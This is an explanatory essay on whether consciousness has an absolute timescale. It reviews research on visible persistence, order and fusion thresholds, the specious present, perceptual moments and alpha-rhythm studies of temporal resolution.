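# Neural integration windows, the specious present and whether consciousness has an absolute timescale

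## What would it mean for consciousness to have a timescale?

Conscious experience takes up time and also presents things as happening in time. People see things move, hear one note follow another and feel an ache go on. Psychologists have measured how finely people can tell events apart in time and how long a period they combine what they see and hear over, and certain durations recur. Philosophers and some neuroscientists ask whether these durations belong to consciousness as such, so that anything conscious must run at roughly this pace, or only reflect how fast human nerve cells happen to work.

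The durations fall into three groups. The shortest are tens of milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second) long. A lamp on mains electricity looks steady even though it flickers at least a hundred times a second. According to *The meaningfulness of searching for minimal exposure duration to understand visual perception* (Mamassian and Wexler, 2026), people cannot tell two flashes apart when less than about 15 ms separates them.

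Someone waving a torch at night can write a name in the air, because the light at each point stays visible for hundreds of milliseconds after the torch has moved on. A burning coal moved quickly in the dark also leaves a continuous streak, from which the Belgian physicist Joseph Plateau concluded in 1829 that the sensations light produces must themselves last for some time.

The longest family reaches up to a few seconds. It includes what Kent and Wittmann (2021), in *Time consciousness*, call the experienced moment, which on the orthodox estimate lasts between a few hundred milliseconds and a few seconds. In their example, people who hear "Hey Jude" sung hear two separate words and also hear them together as one phrase.

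### Four durations in one experience

"The experience lasted a tenth of a second" can mean several different things. The philosopher Barry Dainton, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Specious Present*, separates four quantities, using the example of a person who watches a shooting star:

- **R**, the duration of the event itself, here the star's passage across the sky;
- **T**, the duration of the stimulus at the sense organs, here the time for which the star's light falls on the retinas;
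- **O**, the duration of the resulting experience in clock time;
- **S**, the duration of the experience as the person feels it.

Clock time here means time measured by a clock that travels with the person. This matters because, under special relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about how much time separates two events. Mogensen points out in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) that they will still agree on what the person's own clock read, so O is a definite quantity.

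For a shooting star that is visible for a second or so, the four numbers nearly coincide and the distinctions look idle. A very brief flash pulls them apart. Suppose a lamp across the room flashes for 1 ms. R is 1 ms. Nothing stretches or scrambles the light on its way to the eye, so T is 1 ms as well. (With sound, R and T part company more easily: echoes in a large church lengthen a handclap before it reaches anybody's ears.)

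O is a different matter. The visual experience of a 1 ms flash lasts between 100 and 400 ms, depending on the type of flash and how far the eye has adapted to the light. Psychologists call this visible persistence, and it causes the torch's trail. Weichselgartner and Sperling (1985) report a slightly narrower range for typical persistence, 100 to 300 ms, and find that two classes of measurement give similar values, with some discrepancies.

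Persistence is easily confused with delay, which makes an experience start later but not last longer. Delay occurs because signals take time to travel from the eye and the brain takes time to process them. Dainton puts it at 60 to 500 ms, depending on the person, the sense, the stimulus and the task. With the lowest figures for delay and persistence, the experience of a 1 ms flash begins 60 ms after the flash starts and ends at 160 ms.

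The mismatch between T and O also occurs only with brief stimuli. A violinist can count on the audience to hear two notes of equal length as equally long, which would be impossible if experiences routinely outlasted their causes by large and variable amounts. Persistence shrinks as the stimulus gets longer. The experience of a very brief flash may persist for 100 ms after the flash ends, while the experience of a flash that lasts about 100 ms may not persist at all.

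S, how long the flash feels, has no standard unit. Dainton writes "seconds*" for felt durations, to distinguish them from clock seconds. A minute spent waiting for a pan to boil may contain more than sixty seconds*. He also imagines worlds of the kind Berkeley and Leibniz described, with minds and experiences but nothing physical, in which there would be seconds* but no seconds. Whether or not such worlds are possible, the idea is coherent enough to show that S and O are different concepts.

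For brief flashes, S seems to be insensitive to T. Mamassian and Wexler describe stimuli shorter than 30 to 40 ms as all appearing equally long. Within that range, longer stimuli look stronger. Under Bloch's law (1885), the effective brightness or contrast of a brief stimulus grows roughly in proportion to its duration, because the visual system adds up light over a short period. Mamassian and Wexler tested this with pictures of faces on a fast monitor. A picture shown at full contrast for 2.8 ms looked as strong as one shown for 5.6 ms at 45% contrast, or for 8.3 ms at 32%, where the law predicts 50% and 33%. They tested only three people, and they tested contrast; their remark about equal apparent duration rests on how the pictures looked. Still, the two findings fit together well, since within this range the visual system turns extra duration into extra contrast without giving the viewer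 an impression of extra time.

Felt duration (S) is how long an experience feels, which can differ from how long the person judges it to have lasted. Mogensen imagines someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes, both at the time and afterwards, that it was five, and her mistaken belief does not reduce her suffering. S is hard to measure because experiments mostly collect judgements, and Mogensen notes that almost none of the published psychology of time perception is about felt duration as such. There is some evidence that felt and judged duration can differ. For tones lasting up to half a minute, people's reports that time is passing quickly or slowly are unrelated to their estimates of the tones' length, though the two are related for longer durations.

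### Thresholds, windows and the specious present

Most of the numbers in this field measure something other than O or S, and many are thresholds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Time Perception* distinguishes the fusion threshold, the shortest gap at which two stimuli no longer seem simultaneous, from the order threshold, the shortest gap at which a person can tell which came first. An integration window, by contrast, is the stretch of time over which a particular process combines its inputs into a single result, as vision does when it sums the light of a brief flash. A brain can have many windows of different lengths open at once.

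The specious present, by contrast, is the short span that a person seems to experience as a whole, perceiving movement and succession directly rather than remembering or inferring them. Dainton suggests a test in which you clap twice, about a second apart, and ask whether you are still hearing the first clap when the second arrives. Estimates of the span's length range from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, partly because researchers have not all measured the same thing.

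People easily confuse these quantities, most often by taking a threshold for the length of an experience. Dainton cites a finding that two stimuli of about 1 ms each must be some 30 ms apart before people perceive them as a succession. This doesn't show that experience comes in pieces 30 ms long. Suppose two lamps side by side each flash for 1 ms, the right one 40 ms after the left. An observer with a 30 ms threshold sees the left lamp flash first. But if each flash is visible for 100 ms, the two experiences overlap for 60 ms, and each lasts more than three times as long as the threshold. The observer has detected the difference between the two onsets, which doesn't determine how long either experience lasts.

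The shortest possible experience therefore needs its own measurements, which Dainton reports range from 25 to 240 ms depending on the task and the stimulus. The same caution applies to very short exposures. Lanfranco and colleagues reported in 2024 that pictures shown for as little as 0.4 ms, which is a value of T, could affect people's behaviour. Mamassian and Wexler reply that such pictures act as very low-contrast pictures and leave a visual trace that remains available long after the screen goes blank.

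A threshold also doesn't give the length of the specious present. Dainton's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) distinguishes an experience of succession from a mere succession of experiences. Someone who hears the note C and then, in an entirely separate episode, the note D has had two experiences in a row but has not heard C give way to D. To hear that, they must experience the two notes together, as one after the other. A threshold measures how close together the notes can be before the listener can no longer distinguish them, so it doesn't show how far apart they can be and still be heard together.

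Integration windows are harder to classify, because some of them might turn out to be stretches of experience. Kent and Wittmann warn against assuming that they are. A process that pools signals over 200 ms may be useful to the brain without affecting how long the present seems. They also claim that these short units, which they call functional moments, are not conscious, and that experience begins only when the brain joins them into something longer. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch disagree, at least by implication. They defend integrated information theory, a mathematical account of the amount and kind of consciousness a system has, and they think a single experience lasts about a hundred milliseconds. Kent and Wittmann's warning is easier to accept than their further claim, because a measured window is compatible with either position.

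Visible persistence is not the specious present either, although both involve something staying in view after it has happened. White (2020), in *The perceived present*, notes that persistence arises partly in the retina, well before the brain identifies the stimulus. He also argues that if the perceived present consisted of persistence, it would include a very brief flash but not a 100 ms flash that left no persistence, which is implausible.

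### Absolute and relative views

If all these durations were known exactly, would they show that consciousness has a timescale of its own? On the absolute view, the existence, character or amount of experience depends on durations in clock time. On the relative view, these depend only on the order of a system's processes and the ratios between their durations.

Uniform rescaling separates the two. It speeds up or slows down every process in a system by the same factor, which changes every duration in clock time but keeps the ratios between them the same. If everything in a brain ran twice as fast, a threshold of 30 ms would become 15 ms, a flash that was visible for 100 ms would be visible for 50 ms, and a specious present of one second would last half a second.

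Mogensen imagines that probes record all the neural activity of a woman called Simone from birth to death, and that engineers later use the recordings to simulate her whole life on a computer several times, at different speeds. One run takes under an hour and another takes decades. He assumes for the sake of argument that such a simulation would be conscious. Many people then find it natural to say that each run contains the same experiences and is exactly as good or bad for the person living it as the others. This is the intuition behind the relative view.

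Someone who rejects the relative view has at least three different claims available, and they need different arguments.

**Existence.** Experience might occur only in systems that run within a certain range of speeds. On this claim, if we slowed Simone's simulation until each of her thoughts took a century, there might be no experience at all. Integrated information theorists have written that an instant of consciousness lasts from a few tens to a few hundreds of milliseconds, not microseconds or minutes. If this describes only human experience, it doesn't establish the claim, because ruling out experience in systems with shorter or longer instants would take a further premise. The claim is also much stronger than the common thought that experience takes time. Galen Strawson, whom Dainton quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness*, takes it for granted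 that no experience can occur at a durationless instant. That rules out only a duration of zero, so an experience could still last a billionth of a second or a year.

**Character.** Perhaps experience can occur at any speed but feels different at different speeds, even when every ratio is the same. Tononi and Koch write that experience "flows at a particular speed", and someone who holds this view would count that speed as part of what the experience is like. The fast Simone and the slow Simone would go through the same states in the same order, but their lives would feel different.

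**Amount.** Two runs might feel the same from the inside but contain different amounts of experience, if the right measure of amount is clock time. Mogensen holds this view about pain. He grants that Simone's lives all feel alike but denies that they must therefore contain equal amounts of what is good or bad for her. *The subject in subjective time*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposing, relative view, starting from minds whose functions have all sped up or slowed down together.

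The three claims are largely independent. Mogensen's example shows that a person can accept the claim about amount without accepting the claim about character. Someone might also think that consciousness fails above some enormous speed, but that differences in speed below that limit don't affect its character or amount. An argument for the absolute view is usually an argument for only one of the three claims, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

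Measuring order thresholds in humans cannot by itself decide between the absolute and the relative view. Suppose researchers found a threshold of exactly 30 ms in everyone they tested. An absolutist could say that conscious succession requires 30 ms, while a relativist could say that it requires a fixed number of processing steps, which take 30 ms in human brains. Both views fit the result because human brains are built from the same sorts of cell and run at much the same speed, so testing more people would not favour either. The views make different predictions only for systems that run at different speeds but keep the same ratios between the durations of their internal processes. If the ratios also changed, they might explain a change in experience instead of the speed.

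## How close together can two events be before we lose their order?

To measure an order threshold, an experimenter presents two brief stimuli, say a flash on the left and a flash on the right, and asks which came first. The experimenter varies the gap between onsets from trial to trial. At very short gaps people guess and get about half the answers right, and at long gaps they are almost always right. Researchers usually define the threshold as the gap at which people are right 75% of the time.

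To measure a fusion threshold, the experimenter asks whether there were one or two stimuli, or whether two stimuli were simultaneous. These questions differ slightly, since two lamps on opposite sides of a room look like two lamps even when they flash together. In the simultaneity version, the threshold is usually the gap at which people answer "simultaneous" half the time. *Event timing in human vision* (Arstila, Georgescu and colleagues, 2020) points out that these criteria are only conventions (some researchers use 70.7% correct for order). Simultaneity and order tasks also produce curves of different shapes, so a 30 ms threshold in one doesn't mean the same thing as a 30 ms threshold in the other.

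### The classic measurements

In the nineteenth century, the Austrian physiologist Sigmund Exner made some of the first measurements. He could hear two clicks rather than one when they were only about 2 ms apart. Two electric sparks, side by side at the centre of his gaze, had to be 44 ms apart before he recognised them as successive.

Susan Pockett repeated Exner's work with modern equipment in 2003, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Relevant Empirical Findings (Psychology, Psychophysics, Neuroscience)* gives her results. Her subjects began to see two 1 ms flashes as separate when they were 45 to 50 ms apart, which is close to Exner's figure. Two clicks 2 ms apart sounded different from a single click, but subjects heard two distinct sounds only at 10 to 20 ms. Exner may have counted pairs that only sounded different from a single click as pairs heard as two sounds.

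Ira Hirsh and Carl Sherrick ran the best-known experiments in 1961. Their listeners could hear two separate sounds when the gap was 2 ms, but needed about 20 ms to say reliably which came first. Surprisingly, the 20 ms figure hardly changed with lights in different places, taps on different fingers, or mixed pairs such as a light and a sound. The German psychologist Ernst Pöppel later put the figure at about 30 ms for every sense. Hirsh and Sherrick's subjects had practised a lot, so Dainton suspects that Pöppel's figure is more accurate for most people.

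| Sense | What people had to judge | Threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | One click or two | about 2 ms | Exner; Hirsh and Sherrick |
| Hearing | Two clearly distinct clicks | 10–20 ms | Pockett |
| Vision | Whether two sparks were successive | 44 ms | Exner |
| Vision | One flash or two | 45–50 ms | Pockett |
| Vision | Whether two bars appeared together | 21–40 ms | Arstila and colleagues |
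| Touch | Whether two touches were simultaneous | 20–30 ms | Earlier studies cited by Arstila and colleagues |
| Sight with sound | Whether a flash and a beep were simultaneous | can exceed 100 ms | Earlier studies cited by Arstila and colleagues |
| Hearing, vision, touch and mixed pairs | Which came first | about 20 ms, after practice | Hirsh and Sherrick |
| Any one sense | Whether two events were successive | about 30 ms | Pöppel |

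The figures for vision look inconsistent. Hirsh and Sherrick's subjects could put two lights in order when they were 20 ms apart, but Exner could not see that his sparks were successive when they were 40 ms apart. Practice may explain some of the difference, and apparent motion may explain more. Two lights that flash in different places in quick succession can look like one light jumping across, and the direction of the jump reveals which flashed first.

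Arstila and colleagues tried to remove this cue by fading two bars in over about 40 ms. The 34 students whose answers they analysed still had low thresholds for judging order, which the paper gives as 21 to 25 ms in its results and 26 to 30 ms in its discussion. But the students' average scores don't reach 75% correct until the gap is between 33 and 42 ms, so the lower figures are probably partly a product of the statistical model. The students' simultaneity thresholds were also 8 to 10 ms lower if they had done the order task first, so about half an hour of a related task seems to have shortened the threshold by a quarter to a third.

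### What people keep when they lose the order

A person who can't say which of two stimuli came first may still have some information about their order. Efron (1973), in *Conservation of temporal information by perceptual systems*, showed two observers a red flash and a green flash, each lasting 20 ms, with the second starting up to 20 ms after the first. The observers saw a single yellow flash and could not tell which colour had come first. Half a second later they saw another red and green pair, in the same order or the reverse, and had to say whether the two yellow flashes looked the same.

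They could do this easily. Red followed by green gave a slightly greenish yellow, and green followed by red gave a slightly orange one, because the later colour had more influence on the blend. Blue and yellow flashes blended into white, tinged with whichever colour came last.

Similarly, two tones that started 2 ms apart sounded like a single chord, but listeners could tell the two orders apart because the later tone dominated the pitch. In another version, Efron let listeners lengthen the first tone and shorten the second until the chord matched one with the tones in reverse order. By then the first tone had nearly fifteen times as much energy as the second.

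To test whether the colours simply mix in the retina, Yund and Efron (1974), in *Dichoptic and dichotic micropattern discrimination*, sent the red flash to one eye and the green flash to the other. Only one of their three subjects, who was also an author, could fuse the colours steadily enough to do the task, and he could still distinguish the two orders when the flashes started 2 ms apart. All three could do the equivalent task with one tone in each ear. Although the colour result comes from one person, the experiments together suggest that at least some of the blending happens in the brain, after the signals from the two eyes or ears meet.

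An order threshold is therefore the shortest gap at which people can perceive or report succession, and the brain may register much shorter gaps. Locating sounds is an extreme case. If headphones deliver a click to each ear a few hundred microseconds (millionths of a second) apart, the listener hears one click, shifted towards the ear that received it first. The brain has used the order of the clicks, but the listener experiences it as a difference in location.

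Efron also tried to measure how short an experience can be. He had people compare the durations of sounds and lights presented in immediate succession. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded in 1970 that all stimuli shorter than about 120 to 130 ms produce an experience of the same minimum length. That minimum lies between 120 and 240 ms for vision and between 120 and 170 ms for hearing. If so, a 10 ms flash and a 100 ms flash stay visible for equally long, which fits the finding that persistence shrinks as a flash gets longer. For stimuli beyond 120 to 130 ms, the experience lengthened smoothly with the stimulus.

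Ernst Mach had reported a much lower limit of 40 ms, below which a stimulus seems to have no duration. The two limits are compatible because Mach's concerns felt duration, while Efron's concerns clock time. Efron's numbers are less certain, since other estimates of the minimum are much lower.

### Is there a central timing unit?

According to Dainton's summary, fusion thresholds are 2 to 3 ms for sounds, about 10 ms for touch and about 20 ms for vision, as one would expect if they depended on how fast each sense organ works. Hirsh and Sherrick found that order thresholds don't differ between the senses in this way. They inferred that order thresholds depend instead on a central "time-organizing system" in the brain that serves all the senses.

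In Pöppel's version of the idea, this system has a unit of about 30 ms. The first signal starts a unit, which contains no before or after. If the second signal arrives within that unit, the person perceives the two events as simultaneous, and if it arrives later, as successive. A brain rhythm of 30 to 40 cycles a second could supply the unit, since each cycle lasts 25 to 33 ms.

Some of the shorter durations in the literature are compatible with Pöppel's view because they come from tasks that people can do without perceiving that one event came before another. *Perceiving temporal structure within and between the senses*, a 2025 review, puts the shortest silent gap people can detect at 2 to 3 ms for clicks and noise and at roughly 6 to 17 ms for pure tones. Timing differences of only a few hundred microseconds matter for locating a click.

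Variation in the order thresholds themselves is harder to reconcile with a central unit. Arstila and colleagues cite thresholds of 10 ms for tones of different pitch and about 60 ms for clicks. For a flash and a beep, simultaneity thresholds can exceed 100 ms. But a defender of the central unit can attribute at least some of this variation to the senses. If the time a signal takes to travel from the eye varies a lot between trials, people will make mistakes about order however precise the central system is.

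Kelber and Ulrich (2026), in *Evidence against independence of peripheral latencies and central threshold in temporal-order perception*, used a method that separates the two sources of error, in which subjects could answer "light first", "sound first" or "simultaneous". Suppose the light's signal takes 40 ms longer than the sound's to reach the central system, and the central system needs the signals to arrive at least 25 ms apart to register their order. People will then answer "light first" when the light leads by at least 65 ms, and "sound first" when it leads by 15 ms or less.

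The 40 ms delay shifts both boundaries equally, so they stay 50 ms apart, which is twice the central threshold. If the delay varies from trial to trial, the boundaries blur, but their average positions stay the same distance apart. Half that distance is therefore the central threshold, which should be the same for any pair of stimuli if there is a single central unit.

The threshold for judging which of two events came first varied with the kind of events. Five people, including Kelber, each did 20,000 trials over 20 one-hour sessions. Their thresholds averaged 25 ms for two lights and 100 ms for a light and a sound, and the second was higher for all five. In a second experiment, with ten other people, the average was 152 ms for a bright light with a loud sound and 182 ms for a dim light with a soft sound. Seven of the ten had clearly higher thresholds for the weaker pair, and one had a clearly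 lower one. These are small samples, but each person's threshold rests on thousands of judgements, and the difference between two lights and a light with a sound is large.

Defenders of the single unit can best reply that people may be more cautious about light and sound, answering "simultaneous" whenever they are unsure, even if they have some impression of the order. Kelber and Ulrich accept that shifts in caution can affect the threshold for light and sound, which rose with practice in two of their five subjects and fell in one. But such caution can't explain differences between the senses when people have to choose one order or the other, and experiments that require this choice have also found large differences.

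Kelber and Ulrich suggest that a fast rhythm of about 40 cycles a second (25 ms per cycle) might set the threshold within a sense, and that the slower alpha rhythm (about 100 ms per cycle) might set it between senses. These cycle lengths are strikingly close to their average thresholds, but individual thresholds varied widely, from 14 to 37 ms for two lights and from 59 to 143 ms for light and sound. They call the proposal promising and say that it needs more development. Even if it is right, there would be no single unit for all the senses.

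If there were a single unit, someone whose unit was long should also have long order thresholds in every sense, so people's thresholds should be correlated across the senses. Kelber and Ulrich's individual results show no sign of this. The person with the lowest threshold for two lights, 14 ms, had the highest for light and sound, 143 ms. But their five participants are far too few to estimate a correlation. A proper test would need many more people and separate measurements in hearing, vision and touch.

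### How far does practice shorten the thresholds?

Efron cites order thresholds of about 60 ms in untrained people, against Hirsh and Sherrick's 20 ms. Donald Broadbent and Peter Ladefoged saw the threshold for sounds start above 150 ms and fall steeply as their subjects got used to the task. (In patients with damage to the dominant temporal lobe, it can be anywhere from 150 to 600 ms.)

In *Multisensory Perceptual Learning of Temporal Order*, three groups practised the order task for ten days, each with a different kind of stimulus. The average threshold fell from 82 to 45 ms for sounds, from 275 to 102 ms for lights, and from 305 to 134 ms for light and sound together.

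Thresholds for different senses were still far apart at the end of the ten-day experiment, when most of the improvement had levelled off, and twenty sessions did not close the gap for Kelber and Ulrich's subjects either. This counts against the idea that practice removes bad habits, such as attending to the wrong cue, until only a common central limit remains. That idea would explain why Hirsh and Sherrick's experienced subjects all had thresholds of about 20 ms, but Hirsh and Sherrick also presented the same pair repeatedly before each answer, which might have helped to even out their results.

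Practice also lowers simultaneity thresholds for sight and sound. In *Perceptual learning shapes multisensory causal inference via two distinct mechanisms*, three days of practice roughly halved them. O'Brien, Chan and Setti (2020), in *Audio-Visual Training in Older Adults*, found that three days of training with feedback also narrowed the window in which people with an average age of 74 combine sight and sound. Bruns, Paumen and Röder (2025), in *Perceptual training of audiovisual simultaneity judgments generalizes across spatial locations*, found that the improvement carries over to locations where people hadn't practised.

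Transfer of practice from one sense to another is a better test of a central timer, but the results are mixed. In the ten-day experiment, practice with light and sound together improved order judgements for lights but not for sounds. *Superior Visual Timing Sensitivity in Auditory But Not Visual World Class Drum* (Matthews, Welch and Festa, 2018) compared musicians from top drum corps with members of the colour guard, who perform the corps' visual displays. Only the musicians had superior visual timing. Musical training may sharpen a timing skill that vision also uses, although people with unusually fine timing may be more likely to become drummers.

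These results show that "30 to 100 ms" is a range of limits rather than a single constant. A person's limit depends on the senses involved, the strength of the stimuli, the question asked and the amount of practice, and it can fall outside that range. Values of 20 to 30 ms recur when people judge two brief, simple stimuli within one sense, and a central mechanism may well compare arrival times. But the evidence is against that mechanism having one fixed threshold, so Pöppel's 30 ms can't serve as a general minimum for the experience of succession.

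## Do brain rhythms cut perception into frames?

Perhaps people lose the order of events that are close in time because the brain gathers signals into packets and keeps no record of the order within each one. The American psychologist John Stroud proposed something like this in 1955. Under his perceptual moment hypothesis, the brain handles its input in successive packets, which defenders of the idea usually take to last about 100 ms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them also think that everything within one packet looks simultaneous, as in Pöppel's 30 ms unit.

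The British psychologist Alan Allport saw that a moment of 100 ms could work in two ways. Moments might be separate, each starting where the last one stopped, like the frames of a film. Or there might be one travelling moment, a window that slides forward smoothly and always covers the most recent 100 ms. The brain pools signals over 100 ms in both cases, but only separate moments have borders. If moments are separate, two flashes 40 ms apart would look simultaneous when they land in the same moment and successive when a border falls between them. If the moment travels, how the flashes look would depend only on the gap between them, not on when the pair arrives.

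In 1968 Allport tested whether perceptual moments are separate or travelling, using a line that stepped down a screen repeatedly. Suppose the line has twelve positions and spends 10 ms at each, and a moment lasts 100 ms. The observer should see ten lines at once, with a dark gap where two are missing. If moments are separate, the first contains lines 1 to 10, which leaves the gap at 11 and 12. The next contains 11, 12 and 1 to 8, which leaves it at 9 and 10, so the gap moves up while the line moves down. If the moment travels, the gap is always at the two positions the line will reach next, so it moves down too. Allport's observers saw the gap move in the same direction as the line.

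This counts against the idea that perception is divided into separate moments whose contents all look simultaneous. But Allport also pointed out that the brain could process signals in batches without losing all information about their order within a batch. For example, the tint of Efron's yellow flashes preserved some information about order.

If experience consisted of whole moments, its duration should also increase one moment at a time, but Efron found that it increased smoothly. The idea of the perceptual moment gradually lost support, until evidence from an illusion and from brain recordings revived it.

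### Wheels that turn backwards

Wagon wheels in films often seem to turn backwards because cinemas show motion as separate pictures, 24 a second. The spokes all look alike, so if each one moves three-quarters of the way to the next spoke's position between pictures, viewers see the shorter movement, a quarter of the way backwards.

Purves, Paydarfar and Andrews reported in 1996 that people can see the same reversal in steady light, without a camera. They took this as a sign that the visual system itself takes samples. VanRullen, Reddy and Koch reported in 2005 that the illusion is strongest when the pattern repeats about ten times a second, and that it depends on attention. Sampling at a rate between ten and twenty times a second would make such a pattern appear to reverse, because the pattern would advance by more than half its spacing, but less than all of it, between samples.

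Kline, Holcombe and Eagleman had offered a different explanation in 2004. The visual system has detectors for motion in each direction, and a repeating pattern that moves forwards also weakly excites the detectors for backward motion. As someone stares at the pattern, the forward detectors adapt and respond less, so the backward detectors sometimes determine the direction the person sees. This would explain why the reversal in steady light takes time to appear and then comes and goes, whereas a film can produce it at once. Kline and colleagues also showed people two copies of a moving pattern side by side. If the visual system took snapshots of the whole scene, both copies should reverse together, but people often saw one reverse without the other.

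A defender of sampling can reply that attention samples each object separately, but then no single frame contains the whole visual scene. Kline and colleagues did not rule out discrete perception, but they concluded that there was "little meaningful evidence in support of it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

### One cycle, one frame

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records rhythmic changes in the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The alpha rhythm, strongest over visual areas at the back of the head, runs at about 8 to 12 cycles a second (hertz, or Hz), so one cycle lasts about as long as Stroud's moment.

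According to the alpha hypothesis, this is no coincidence. *New methods for oscillation analyses push new theories of discrete cognition* (Lundqvist and Wutz, 2021) gives the hypothesis's central rule, which is that the brain combines two signals that fall within the same cycle into one event and separates signals that fall in different cycles. A faster rhythm has shorter cycles, so two flashes a given time apart are more likely to fall in different cycles. People with faster alpha should therefore have finer temporal resolution, meaning that they can tell events apart at shorter gaps.

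The length of a cycle in milliseconds is 1,000 divided by the frequency in hertz, which gives 125 ms at 8 Hz and about 83 ms at 12 Hz. If two very brief flashes start 40 ms apart and can arrive at any point in the cycle, the chance that a border between frames falls between them is 40 ms divided by the cycle length.

| Alpha frequency | Length of one cycle | Chance of separating flashes 40 ms apart | Gap at which the chance is 50% |
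|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Hz | 125 ms | 32% | 62.5 ms |
| 10 Hz | 100 ms | 40% | 50 ms |
| 12 Hz | 83 ms | 48% | 42 ms |

On this simple version, someone with 12 Hz alpha should have a fusion threshold a third lower than someone with 8 Hz alpha.

### Do people with faster alpha have finer resolution?

Samaha and Postle (2015), in *The Speed of Alpha-Band Oscillations Predicts the Temporal Resolution of Visual Perception*, tested 23 people and excluded three who performed close to chance, leaving 20. On half the trials a light flashed twice, for 40 ms each time, with a dark gap of 10 to 50 ms. On the other half it flashed once for 90 to 130 ms, matching the length of the two-flash sequences so that people couldn't use duration as a clue.

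People with faster alpha had lower thresholds. The correlation was −0.50 for alpha measured while people rested with their eyes closed, and −0.61 for alpha measured just before the flashes (−1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is no relation).

Alpha also ran slightly faster before a person's correct answers than before the same person's mistakes. This makes it harder to attribute the result to differences between people, such as age or tiredness. But the difference in speed was only a few hundredths of a hertz, which shortens a 95 ms cycle by about half a millisecond at most. Samaha and Postle suggest that the EEG mixes the rhythm of the relevant nerve cells with that of others, which would make the change look smaller than it is.

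In *Individual Differences in Alpha Frequency Drive Crossmodal Illusory Perception*, Cecere, Rees and Romei (2015) used an illusion in which a single flash looks like two if two beeps accompany it. Their 22 volunteers saw a 12 ms flash together with one beep, and heard a second beep 36 to 204 ms after the first. The illusion became less common as the gap between the beeps grew, and the window in which people mostly saw it averaged about 100 ms. People with longer alpha cycles had longer windows, with a correlation of 0.70.

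Buergers and Noppeney (2022), in *The role of alpha oscillations in temporal binding*, found neither relation when they tested 20 people over several days. They showed one or two flashes with no sound, one sound or two sounds. Neither a person's usual alpha frequency nor its value just before a trial predicted how well the person distinguished one flash from two, or their bias, meaning a general readiness to give one answer whatever the stimulus. Buergers and Noppeney measured bias separately because, if every trial has two flashes, researchers can't tell whether people who answer "two" more often see better or just prefer that answer.

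Samaha and Romei (2024), in *Alpha-Band Frequency and Temporal Windows in Perception*, then combined 27 experiments on vision, or on vision and hearing together. They estimated the true correlation at 0.46, with a likely range of 0.39 to 0.53. If they are right, alpha frequency accounts for about a fifth of the differences between people on these tasks. A study of 20 people would also miss a correlation of that size nearly half the time, so one null result is not surprising. (Samaha and Postle also analysed only 20 people, so they were somewhat lucky to find the effect.)

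Samaha and Romei have more specific complaints about the null study. Its flashes appeared 15 degrees to the left of where people were looking, roughly at the blind spot of the left eye, so some people may have done the task with only one eye. The single flashes were also shorter than the two-flash sequences, so people could use duration as a clue. These complaints are reasonable, though Samaha and Romei raised them after seeing the result. They also concede that Buergers and Noppeney, who ran many more trials per person, had a much better chance of detecting a trial-to-trial link between alpha and performance, and still didn't find one.

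A meta-analysis can only combine the results that researchers report. Samaha and Romei calculate that 112 unpublished studies with an average correlation of zero would make their average correlation negligible, but their plots of the published results do not rule out some publication bias. Schoffelen, Pesci and Noppeney grouped the studies more selectively in *Alpha oscillations and temporal binding windows in perception*, published the same year. Their correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.49 depending on the grouping, as Samaha and Romei report in *Alpha-band Brain Dynamics and Temporal Processing*. A method that tries to correct for publication bias gave estimates of similar size, but fewer of them were statistically significant.

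Schoffelen and colleagues also criticise how much analyses vary between studies. Researchers can measure alpha with the eyes open or closed, choose among dozens of electrodes, and decide whose answers are too erratic to use. These choices can change the result. In Deodato and Melcher's study of 38 people, faster alpha was associated with a lower fusion threshold, but the correlation no longer held when the analysis included people whose answers varied a lot from trial to trial. Excluding such people may be right, since their thresholds are hard to measure, but it also gives researchers some freedom to obtain the result they expect.

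More recent results are also mixed. *Parietal alpha frequency shapes own-body perception* (2026) used a measure of sensitivity that bias doesn't affect, and reports strong evidence that alpha frequency affects how people combine signals from different senses over time. *No Evidence That Resting‐State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism Underlying Motion‐Position Illusions* (2025) found no link between alpha frequency and illusions in which people see a moving object in the wrong place. Samaha and Romei had mentioned such illusions, whose size corresponds to a delay of 30 to 80 ms, among the effects that fit within one alpha cycle.

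Alpha's peak frequency also drifts over time. Balaji, Schnitzler and Lange (2026), in *Spontaneous Fluctuations in Alpha Peak Frequency along the Posterior-to-Anterior Cortical Plane*, measured it second by second in resting adults and found that the drift was greater nearer the front of the brain. If alpha sets the length of perceptual frames, a person's frames must keep changing length too.

The correlation is probably real but smaller than the early studies suggested. The evidence is stronger for differences between people than for changes within one person, although the alpha hypothesis predicts both.

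### Changing the rhythm

Experimenters can also try to change the rhythm and see whether perception changes too. One method, transcranial alternating current stimulation, passes a weak alternating current through electrodes on the scalp in the hope that the brain's own rhythm will match it. Cecere, Rees and Romei applied the current slightly below or above each person's alpha frequency. Samaha and Romei report that the slower current lengthened the window for the double-flash illusion and the faster current shortened it. They also cite a 2017 experiment by Minami and Amano, in which the same method changed the speed at which a moving border seemed to jitter.

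These experiments are better evidence of a causal link than any correlation. But while the current is on, it obscures the EEG signal, so it is hard to check whether the brain's rhythm followed the current.

Mioni and colleagues (2020) used the method to study how long intervals seem. People learned a standard interval and then judged whether other intervals matched it, while they received current at their own alpha frequency or slightly above or below it. Intervals seemed longer when the current's frequency was higher, as if an internal clock had ticked more often. The result supports perceptual frames only if people judge duration by something like counting frames. An internal clock could tick at the alpha rate without dividing up what people see.

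Rhythmic sights or sounds may also speed up or slow down the brain's rhythm. Ronconi and Melcher (2017), in *The Role of Oscillatory Phase in Determining the Temporal Organization of Perception*, compared rhythms of 8.5 and 11.5 Hz. The faster rhythm should have helped people to see two flashes, but in the first experiment the difference was only marginally significant and went the other way. In the second, people tended to report two flashes more often after either alpha rhythm than after a slower one. They describe the evidence as mixed on whether changing the rhythm changes people's temporal resolution.

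In a later experiment, Ronconi, Busch and Melcher (2018, *Alpha-band sensory entrainment alters the duration of temporal windows in visual perception*) exposed people to sensory rhythms 2 Hz above or below their individual alpha frequency, then tested their performance at many closely spaced moments. Accuracy rose and fell more quickly after the faster rhythm.

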